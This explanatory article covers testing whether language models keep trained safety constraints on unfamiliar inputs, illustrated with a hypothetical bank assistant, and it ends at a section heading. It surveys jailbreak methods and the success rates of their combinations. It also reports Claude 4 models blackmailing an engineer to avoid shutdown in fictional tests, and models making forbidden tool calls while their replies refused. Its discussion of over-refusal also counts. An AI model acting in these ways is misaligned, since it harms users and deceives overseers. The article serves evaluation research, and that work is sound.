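# Testing whether a trained model keeps its behavioural constraints on inputs unlike its training data

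## Why a trained constraint can hold on familiar inputs and fail on new ones

Developers train large language models, which are programs that generate text, to follow certain rules, such as refusing to help make a weapon or never passing on private data. A rule imposed by training is called a behavioural constraint. Ordinary software enforces a rule with code that runs every time, but a behavioural constraint exists only as a tendency in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This tendency can be strong on inputs that resemble the training examples and weak on others, so developers need to test whether a constraint holds on inputs unlike the training data.

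A hypothetical bank offers its customers an AI assistant that explains charges, looks up balances and drafts letters. The bank has trained it never to reveal one customer's data to another. The engineers know that the assistant follows this rule in the conversations they wrote for it, but they don't yet know whether it will do so when a customer writes in Welsh, uploads a photo of a letter, or asks for something nobody thought of during training.

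### How training imposes the rule

The bank starts with a model that learned languages, file formats, programming and much else from pretraining on an enormous amount of text. The engineers then add the constraint in two ways. In fine-tuning, they collect example conversations with the responses they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make such responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or a second model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour the responses that scored well. The engineers reward results on the examples they chose and never enter the rule as an instruction the program must execute, so the model's behaviour on other inputs depends on how it generalises.

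Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on as few as 800 forbidden requests, each paired with a flat refusal, along with 2,500 harmless ones. The model then did well on plainly worded harmful requests from other collections. It did poorly on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The tests used four kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training set: prompts that users had shared online, requests in cipher, requests put in the past tense, and persuasion.

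### What a random split measures

The training distribution is the range of inputs on which the developer trained the model to keep the constraint, together with how often each kind appears. Developers usually test a trained model on randomly chosen examples that they held out of training. Suppose the bank has 10,000 example conversations, trains its assistant on 9,000 and tests it on the other 1,000, and the assistant leaks data in two of the test conversations. The violation rate of 0.2% is a fair estimate for similar conversations.

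A random split estimates how often the model breaks the constraint only on inputs distributed like the training data. Suppose inputs fall into kinds, that kind *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the training distribution, and that the model breaks the constraint on that kind at a rate *r*ₖ. The random split then estimates the sum of *p*ₖ*r*ₖ over all kinds. Customers send the kinds in different shares, *q*ₖ, so the rate in use is the sum of *q*ₖ*r*ₖ. If a kind is missing from the training distribution, its *p*ₖ is zero, and its *r*ₖ has no effect on the estimate, however high it is. For example, if 5% of real requests ask the assistant to export records to a file, a kind absent from the bank's examples, and it leaks in 30% of those, the true rate is about 1.7%, over eight times the measured rate (again illustrative). A bigger random test set would narrow the margin of error but would still estimate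 the wrong rate.

Repetition within a dataset makes the problem worse. *Intent Laundering* (2026), an analysis of public safety datasets, reports that they repeatedly use the same alarming words, which produces considerable duplication. Randomly splitting such a dataset into training and test sets puts near-copies of training examples in the test set.

### Kinds of novelty

Inputs that differ from the training distribution in kind are off-distribution, and they can differ in several ways that are worth keeping apart.

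The smallest change is new wording. *Intent Laundering* replaces the alarming words in harmful requests with neutral ones but keeps the purpose and details. For the bank, the equivalent would be a request for a neighbour's balance that avoids phrases like "private" or "someone else's account".

A constraint can also fail when an input's format or language changes but its meaning does not. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, built sets of attacks that presented the same content in one message or several, as text or as pictures of text, and in English, Welsh or Tamil. Averaged over eight models, the text attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% over several turns, but the number of turns mattered much more for some individual models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns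 and 8.3% only in one. A preview version of GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern when the attack asked for output in Welsh, with success rates of 58% in one message and 4% over several. The differences were larger still with images. About 1% of plain-text attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 25% of those that spread the text over several pictures. The absolute rates are high because Broomfield and colleagues counted any degree of compliance in any run as a success. The differences between formats matter more here, and a tester who tried only one format would have missed them.

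Constraints are worth testing in languages that are rare in the training data, because they sometimes fail there, though not always. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three small models on 572 translated harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the prompts and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9%. But the two Gemini 1.5 models that Broomfield and colleagues tested withstood every plain-text attack in Welsh and Tamil.

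A new task is a bigger change from the training data. The bank trained its assistant on questions and answers, but then a customer asks for a short story or a spreadsheet of sample transactions, and the assistant puts real records in it. A new attack method is different because somebody has designed the input to break the rule. Early experiments in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) show that protection against one method may be weak evidence of protection against another. A popular role-play jailbreak succeeded on 75% of 32 harmful prompts with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which its developer, Anthropic, had apparently trained against role play. With Claude, an attack that hid the request in an encoding still worked on 38% of the prompts, and at least one of the 28 attacks tried worked on each of the 32.

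The last kind of novelty is a change of setting from chat to tool use. Many assistants can now call tools, for example to query a database or send a payment, by emitting a structured command. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, once as chat and again with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, partly because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. The change of setting is also confounded with a change of wording, because only the tool versions of the requests named particular tools.

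In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) therefore wrote a second version of each request that described the aim without naming a tool. They tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six had runs in which the final message refused the request although the model had already made the forbidden tool call. Even when the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) told the model to check authorisation before calling any tool, 219 such cases remained. A tester who read only the bank assistant's replies would score these cases as passes.

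### Abilities that reach further than safety training

One explanation, which Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does. The model can therefore understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the harmful prompts under a Base64 attack, against 3% when they were in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded text, and 91% of its results were unclear. Because the more capable model was more vulnerable to this attack, Wei and colleagues doubted that scale alone would fix the problem.

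They could not inspect either model's training data, so their evidence was indirect. An experiment by Broomfield and colleagues also supports the idea. They had GPT-4o rewrite each incoming picture attack as a plain English instruction and checked whether it would refuse the rewritten version. The success rate of two of the strongest attacks fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 13% to 17%. The model could already refuse these requests, but the unfamiliar format did not trigger a refusal.

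In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who had access to the training data, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional dilemmas where they had tools. Nearly all of the relevant safety training at the time consisted of chat without tools. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agentic work, where the model carries out a task through a series of tool calls. The team considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training for other skills, but concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. As one remedy, they added tool descriptions to the chat exercises, though the tools were of no use for the requests. Misbehaviour in the agentic tests then fell substantially, which is consistent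 with their conclusion.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that safety training mainly regulates the language a model generates, and that a separate process produces its actions. Measurements inside the models only partly support this. Gupta and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level stopped some of the unsafe tool calls, mostly because the model then made no call at all.

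### Several rules that fit the same examples

A constraint can also fail because the model learned a different rule that agreed with the intended one on every training example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, so the training data did not favour the intended rule.

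They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but the intended goal does not. It differs from incompetence, where the agent would have run into an obstacle. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general condition as an environment in which two goals produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour outside it. More training in the same environment cannot separate the two goals, but sometimes a little variety of the right kind is enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent generalised far better, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, the agent kept heading for the usual corner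 until the reward had appeared over quite a large area, so it is not safe to assume that a fixed amount of variety will be enough.

The bank could easily make the same mistake. Suppose that in every forbidden example the customer asks about another person by name. The assistant may learn to withhold data that belongs to anyone but the logged-in customer, or it may learn to refuse any message that names another person. Either rule would score perfectly on the random split. But if a customer gave a stranger's account number without a name, an assistant following the second rule would disclose the data. It would also refuse to tell a customer whether her own payment to Maria Jones had gone through. This is an over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one.

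There is evidence that language models learn shortcuts in refusal training similar to those of game agents. Wang and colleagues examined their fine-tuned model's internal representations and found that familiar harmful requests were clearly separated from harmless ones, while unfamiliar attacks were mixed in with the harmless ones. They also argue that the model had the knowledge it needed, since the attack success rate fell by 60% on average when they drew 128 responses to each attack and took the best. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would have a more than 99% chance of refusing at least once in 128 draws.

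### Conflict with another trained aim

Developers train a model to be helpful, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict, a problem Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. One of their attacks told the model to begin its response with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement, which made a refusal unlikely to follow. With GPT-4, this attack succeeded on 22% of the prompts, compared with 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack forbade the usual vocabulary of refusal and succeeded on 25% of the prompts, but it never worked when the instructions were reversed. The bank's assistant faces a milder conflict every day, because the bank has also rewarded it for settling complaints quickly, and a customer frightened about a fraudulent payment may press for details of the account that received it.

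These causes have a greater effect in combination. An attack that combined the agreeable opening, the ban on refusal words and the Base64 encoding succeeded on 56% of the prompts with GPT-4, compared with 34% for the best of the three alone. Adding further elements raised the success rate to 94%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same idea, with the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can defeat it in combination. If so, a model's resistance to each attack separately would be little evidence that it can resist them together.

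### What held-out tests and red teaming each contribute

Training a model on examples that resemble a failed test can improve its score on that test without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios built to resemble their blackmail tests. About 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour cut the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Better-reasoned responses brought it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. But training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so a good score on the original test had become a much weaker sign of good behaviour in general. Training on a far smaller set of chats, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, worked as well on the original test and better on a broader assessment. The team could detect the difference between the two approaches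 only because it had kept some tests separate from the training.

A held-out test uses material that the developer has used neither to train the model nor to choose between versions of it. Holding out a whole kind of input shows how well the constraint holds on a kind the model was not trained on. For example, the bank could train the assistant without any Welsh conversations and then measure its leak rate in Welsh. Leave-one-group-out testing repeats this for each kind of input in turn. The resulting estimate covers only the kinds of input that the engineers thought to hold out. It also assumes that the model behaves in a test as it does in use, which is doubtful where the model can recognise the test. Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model break its constraints, including combinations that no dataset contains. A single successful input proves that the assistant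 can leak, but the inputs found this way are not a random sample of what customers send, so they can't be used to estimate the leak rate in ordinary use.

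## Turning a constraint into a test that can be scored

"Never reveal one customer's data to another" is clear enough as an instruction to staff, but two testers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the bank's assistant had obeyed it. Suppose a customer asks whether a payment went to the right M. Jones, and the assistant answers that the account belongs to a Maria Jones in Leeds. The customer needed some of that information, but probably not the city. The bank has to decide such cases in writing before it runs any tests, because afterwards the people deciding will know which decision makes the assistant look better.

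### Writing the rule down

The bank must first decide who may ask for a customer's data, since a joint account holder, a parent or somebody with power of attorney may be entitled to see data held in another person's name. The test should therefore depend on what the bank's records authorise the logged-in user to see, whatever the user says in the chat. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a similar approach at the data company Scale AI, where requests are scored on what the user is asking for, even if the user presents them as fiction or claims a profession.

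A model can leak data through a reply, a generated file or a tool call, even if its final message is a refusal, so the scorer needs the record of the whole session.

The test's designer also needs to decide whether a partial disclosure breaks the constraint. The assistant might give the last four digits of an account number, or decline to state Maria's balance but add that she could easily afford the rent. An attacker can also collect small pieces over several messages, so Oathout and colleagues score the whole conversation. Three partial answers that add up to a working hacking tool count as handing over the tool.

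The bank's testable rule might then read:

> While customer A is logged in, the assistant must not state, confirm or let A work out anything in the bank's records about another customer, whether through a reply, file or tool call, unless those records show that A is authorised to see it. The assistant must still answer A's questions about A's own accounts, including payments to and from other customers.

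Under this wording, the mention of Leeds and the remark about the rent are both violations. Testers can break the rule down further into yes/no questions, such as whether the output confirms that a named person has an account. The FORTRESS benchmark from Scale Labs has four to seven such questions for each adversarial prompt, written by experts.

The test requests need the same care. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the ten "political activities" prompts in a published jailbreak study with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many of the prompts asked only whether the model could do something. The bank would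 make the same mistake if its test included "Can you see other people's accounts?", since a truthful yes would not reveal anyone's data.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals attempted, that produce a violation. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as Maria's balance, and an attempt is one conversation aimed at getting it. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same attempt can fail once and succeed the next time.

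Suppose the bank's testers pursue 20 goals with 10 attempts each and find 12 leaks in the 200 transcripts. Eight leaks concern one goal, and four other goals leaked once each. These illustrative transcripts support at least four different rates:

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that leak | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Goals that leak in most attempts | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Goals that leak at least once in 5 attempts | 3 of 20, on average | 15% |
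| Goals that leak at least once in 10 attempts | 5 of 20 | 25% |

The third row comes from drawing five of each goal's ten transcripts at random. The draw always includes a leak for the worst goal and has an even chance of including the single leak for each of the other four, so the expected number of goals with a leak is 1 + 4 × ½ = 3. The first row describes a typical attempt, and the last describes an attacker who keeps trying.

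If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 6% and *k* = 10 this gives 46%, well above the 25% in the table, because the formula assumes all goals are equally easy, while most of the leaks here concern one goal. The rate per attempt is therefore not enough to calculate the rate per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of such differences in difficulty when they varied the randomness of two Llama 2 models. The average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

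### Checking the judge

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an output breaks the constraint. A program can do part of the judging for the bank. If the engineers fill the test database with invented customers, a simple search will find their account numbers in any output, though it will miss a balance given as "a little over four thousand pounds". Searching for refusal phrases is much cruder. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) follows a common practice and counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase like "Sorry, I cannot". An assistant that said "Sorry, I cannot" and then read out the balance would pass this test.

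The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

Most large tests now use a language model as the judge, and the testers need to know how often it is wrong. They have people label a sample of transcripts and compare the labels with the judge's. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real violations that the judge misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean transcripts that it flags. If the true violation rate is *α*, the judge will on average flag a share *m* = (1 − FNR)*α* + FPR(1 − *α*). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange this relation, following a 1978 method by Rogan and Gladen, to recover the true rate:

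*α* = (*m* − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

As an illustration, suppose the bank's staff label 400 transcripts, many of them from an early version of the assistant that leaked often, and find leaks in 100. The judge flags 80 of those, so its false negative rate is 20%. It also flags 9 of the 300 clean ones, a false positive rate of 3%. In the real test it flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts, or 5%. The corrected leak rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Roughly 208 of the 500 flags are real leaks and 292 are false alarms, and the judge has missed another 52 leaks.

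When violations are rare, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms, because nearly all the transcripts are clean. This judge would overstate the leak rate whenever the true rate was below about 13%. Even with 10,000 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval from Lee and colleagues' formula runs from zero to just under 5%. Most of that width comes from having only 300 clean transcripts with human labels, so labelling more of those would narrow the interval far more than running more tests.

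The correction is of little use when the judge is weak. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the basic condition, that the judge must flag real failures more often than it flags clean outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that as the two rates approach each other, the correction's denominator shrinks towards zero and the estimate becomes unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. Without human labels, a report of no failures from this judge would not put any upper limit on the true failure rate.

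The bank's error rates come partly from an early version of the assistant, and they may not hold for the new one or for transcripts of attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, taken from several kinds of attack on four models, and found that only 1,437 were harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance on average. This result probably exaggerates how unreliable judges are over a whole test, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had correctly passed. Judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so adding more of them can't replace human labels.

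Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. With a false positive rate of 3% and independent errors, an assistant that never leaks still has a 26% chance of at least one flag in ten attempts. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. The bank could also have a person read the flagged transcripts before counting a goal as achieved.

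### Answers that are neither refusals nor violations

A recent correction shows how much the definition of a successful jailbreak matters. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an evolutionary search to find jailbreaks for four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed the attacks found for each generation on the others. The first version of the paper counted every response that was not a refusal as a success. The second version, from November 2026, counted a non-refusal only if the judge also labelled it harmful.

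The rate for Gemma 3 is 68.7% by the old criterion and 33.7% by the new one, and for Gemma 4 it is 33.9% and 12.3%. The ranking of the generations stayed the same. The old criterion overstated harmful success by 2 to 3 times for attacks on the model they were developed against, and by 6 to 16 times for transferred attacks. Many transferred attacks got a harmless answer. On Gemma 3, between 44% and 46% of them avoided a refusal, but only 4.5% to 6.7% produced harmful content. At the bank, the equivalent would be a customer who asks for Maria's balance and gets instructions for sending her a payment request.

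The new figures still rely on a small judge model. A larger model confirmed 34 of the 46 harmful labels that Mitra rechecked. Across all 52 responses in the audit, the two judges agreed on harm only slightly more often than chance would predict. Mitra recommends publishing both rates and stating which one is called the attack success rate.

### Measuring over-refusal

An assistant that refused every request would never leak anything, so the bank also has to measure how often its assistant refuses legitimate requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (*r* = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata 7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen2.5 7B's rates were 0.8% and 0.16%. DeepSeek-R1 7B hardly ever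 refused a harmless prompt but answered 29.7% of the toxic ones unsafely.

That comparison is between different models, and a developer who makes one model stricter may still reduce one error while increasing the other. Xue and colleagues trained an uncensored Llama 3 model on refusals mixed with general harmless examples. Attack success on three sets of harmful requests fell from at least 80% to under 2%, but the model then refused 96% of the problems in a school maths benchmark. They think the model had learned to associate refusing with harmless phrases that also appear in harmful requests, such as "Can you help me". When they instead mixed in harmless requests built from the harmful ones, the model refused only 1% of the maths problems, and attack success was between 2% and 8%. Anthropic describes deliberately accepting a similar trade-off with Claude Fable 5, whose cybersecurity filters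 block more benign requests than those of earlier models so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

A good way to detect over-refusal is to pair each attack with a legitimate request on a similar topic, as FORTRESS does. The bank could pair a request for Maria Jones's balance with a customer's question about whether her payment to Maria had arrived. Refusals are easier to score than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal rates across the models (*r* = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (*r* = 0.356). One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

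### Grading the request and the answer

A tester must decide that a request was legitimate before calling its refusal an over-refusal. Oathout and colleagues have graders score the request before they read the response, because knowing how the model answered would bias their judgement of what the user wanted. The graders then score the response by how much the user would still have to supply to cause harm. The two scores determine how serious the finding is. For example, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

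For the same reason, the bank needs to score both how serious the request is and how much the answer reveals. Revealing a customer's new address is much worse if the person asking is looking for a former partner who moved away than if they mistyped an account number. If the assistant confirms only that the former partner is still a customer, the request is just as serious but the answer reveals less.

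Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks grades the attack technique rather than a single conversation. The grade depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools normally gets the lowest level, however reliably it works.

### Comparing rates from different studies

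Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that a measured harm rate can change while the model stays the same, because the rate also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail for this reason. Their two conditions for a meaningful comparison are that the rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare and that the estimates are accurate.

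One of their examples fails the first condition. A published study compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first attack had 392 tries at each goal and the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best specialised jailbreak in that study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of these attacks' apparent power came from repetition.

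The second condition can fail even when two studies use the same judge. In a constructed example, two systems each violate the constraint in half of their outputs, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured failure rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more violations in the first and wrongly flags more compliant outputs in the second.

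Developers' own reports are also hard to compare. VentureBeat reviewed what they publish on prompt injection, in which text in a web page, email or file makes a model follow instructions its user did not authorise. Anthropic gave rates for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test of known attacks, and Meta used a public set of 97 tasks.

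To make rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what counts as success, which goals they sample and what the attacker may do, and count successes in a way that suits the comparison. Testers should also check that complying with each request would violate the rule, and report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. The procedures can differ between tests. For example, the bank's Welsh and English tests will need different wording and perhaps different judges, but can still measure the same rule. Problems with comparability are often impossible to fix afterwards without detailed logs, so the bank should store every transcript with its goal, attempt number and labels so that it can later recalculate the rate in another unit.

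## Cross-validation that holds out whole kinds of input

Once the bank can score a leak consistently, it can measure how often its assistant leaks on kinds of input missing from its training data. Cross-validation is a standard way to test a model on data it has not seen. Engineers split the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data at random, so the test part usually contains the same kinds of input as the training parts. In leave-one-group-out cross-validation, each part is a whole group, such as one language.

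### Choosing the groups

The engineers first label every example with its source dataset, attack family, harm category, language and task. An attack family is a set of attacks that share one method, such as role play. Splitting the data by a different label tests a different kind of generalisation. Leaving out one language at a time tests how well the rule carries over to a new language, but not to a new attack method, because every attack family stays in the training data.

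Groups with different names can contain the same attack. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, trained detectors to recognise attacks in records of 4,047 sessions with an AI agent. A malicious instruction to run a command can reach an agent through a tampered tool, a file or a web page. If the researchers had grouped attacks by route and held out those that came through files, the detectors would still have trained on the same command from web pages. They therefore sorted the attacks into 12 types by what each visibly did, and combined related types into seven groups.

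King and colleagues also held out the harmless sessions from the same hosts as the held-out attacks. The bank should likewise leave out legitimate Welsh requests along with the Welsh attacks. Otherwise the assistant would still train on Welsh, and might even learn that messages in Welsh are always safe to answer.

### Removing near-copies

Near-copies also spoil this kind of test if they fall in different groups. Engineers can find exact copies by comparing the text, and looser ones by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They can then delete the extra copies or put them all in one group. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) checked 18 public datasets for copies and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies shared between datasets. All of these prompts were harmless. Fomin also merged two datasets of attempts to extract a password, because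 both used the same system prompt and had the same aim.

Text comparison can miss other kinds of repetition. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve published attack families and noticed that the prompts in one family all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end. To check whether this had distorted the results, the researchers built 850 new prompts that used the same attack with a different request each time. One detector's success rate changed by less than a percentage point on each of four models, so in this case the repetition had done little harm.

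The bank's attack families may also share goals. If the goal in every family is to get Maria's balance, leaving out one family tests a new method with a familiar goal. To test a new method and a new goal together, the engineers have to leave some goals out of training as well.

### Training, testing and reporting

Suppose there are *n* groups. For each group *i*, the engineers train a model on all the other groups and measure its violation rate *v*ᵢ on group *i*. They then report two figures:

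mean rate = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

worst rate = the largest of *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ

As an illustration, suppose the bank's assistant breaks the rule in 1% of test attacks under ordinary cross-validation. The engineers then train it five more times, leaving out a different attack family each time:

| Attack family left out | Violation rate on that family |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be a joint account holder | 0.5% |
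| Role play | 1% |
| Encoded requests | 2% |
| Small questions spread over many messages | 4% |
| Instructions hidden in an uploaded file | 30% |
| **Mean** | **7.5%** |
| **Worst** | **30%** |

The 1% is the best estimate of how the finished assistant, trained on all five families, will handle more attacks of those kinds. It is also useful for checking that training worked at all.

The mean of 7.5% estimates the violation rate on a sixth family, provided that new families resemble the existing ones. The estimate is rough, since uploaded files account for four fifths of the total, the median is only 2%, and with so few families the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. The mean is more useful for comparing two ways of training the assistant on the same five families.

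The worst rate shows the bank where its protection depends on having trained on that attack. If attackers can choose their method, the worst rate also matters more than the mean, because they will settle on the method that works. The finished assistant will probably do better than 30% against uploaded files, because its training will include them, but the rate could be higher than 30% for attacks the bank has not thought of. Even if a sixth family of attacks were drawn at random from the same pool as the other five, it would have a one in six chance of being the worst.

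The difference between the mean and the worst group can be much larger in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector on Llama 3 8B, with the alarm threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users. It caught 74.2% of attacks on average across the twelve families, but only 0.2% in one of them. When they added examples of that family to the detector's reference data, it caught all of that family's attacks, but its average on the other eleven families fell from about 79% to 73%. On a Mistral model, the same change cut the average on the other families from 47% to under 10% and did not help with the targeted one. If the bank adds uploaded-file attacks to its training data, it therefore needs to run the other four tests again.

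The bank may also use these tests to choose between training methods. The chosen method's score will then be somewhat too good, because the engineers picked it partly for doing well on those families. For a fair estimate, they need to test it on a family that played no part in the choice.

### How much random splits overstate performance

Fomin measured the difference between the two kinds of cross-validation for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and covered jailbreaks, prompt injection, plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless text such as office emails. Each classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, whose input was the internal activity of a language model as it processed a prompt. After merging the two password datasets, Fomin left out each of the resulting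 17 datasets in turn.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and the datasets' official test sets gave 0.997. Leaving out whole datasets reduced the AUC to 0.912. Across four language models from three families, the reduction was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Fomin partly used held-out scores to choose which layer of each model to read, so the true reduction may be slightly larger.

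A detector with an AUC of 0.912 can still be useless. Tehabsim and colleagues' detector caught only 0.2% of the attacks in one family, although its AUC on that family was 0.918. Most of those attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but almost all of them fell below the threshold for being flagged.

Results for individual datasets varied widely. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points lower when the classifier had not trained on other prompts from the same dataset. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B caught 90.8% of one collection of plainly harmful requests but only 42.8% of another. It also caught 98.9% of a set of injection attacks placed in tool results, while the classifier for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them. Ordinary cross-validation did not reveal these failures, since all of the classifiers had an AUC above 0.99 in it.

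### Shortcuts in the training data

One likely reason for the difference is that a classifier can learn to recognise datasets rather than attacks. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label a prompt harmless because it was formatted like an office email, regardless of the instructions it contained. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

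To look for such shortcuts, Fomin broke the models' internal activity down into features and examined the classifier's weight on each. A feature's retention is the smallest value of *w*₋ᵢ / *w* over all the datasets, where *w* is its weight in the full classifier and *w*₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out of training. A feature that indicates an attack wherever it appears should have a retention near 1. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 with Llama and 44% with Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and with Llama the share rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

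These shortcuts may not cause the drop in performance, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Fomin found 14 of them with Llama, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The drop is also not limited to datasets with a single label, since it averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts.

None of seven standard remedies made much difference. They included giving small datasets more weight and training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from. The best improved accuracy by 0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions of internal activity that best identified the dataset reduced accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack,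 so it would be hard to remove only the first.

### Leaving out a dataset or a whole category

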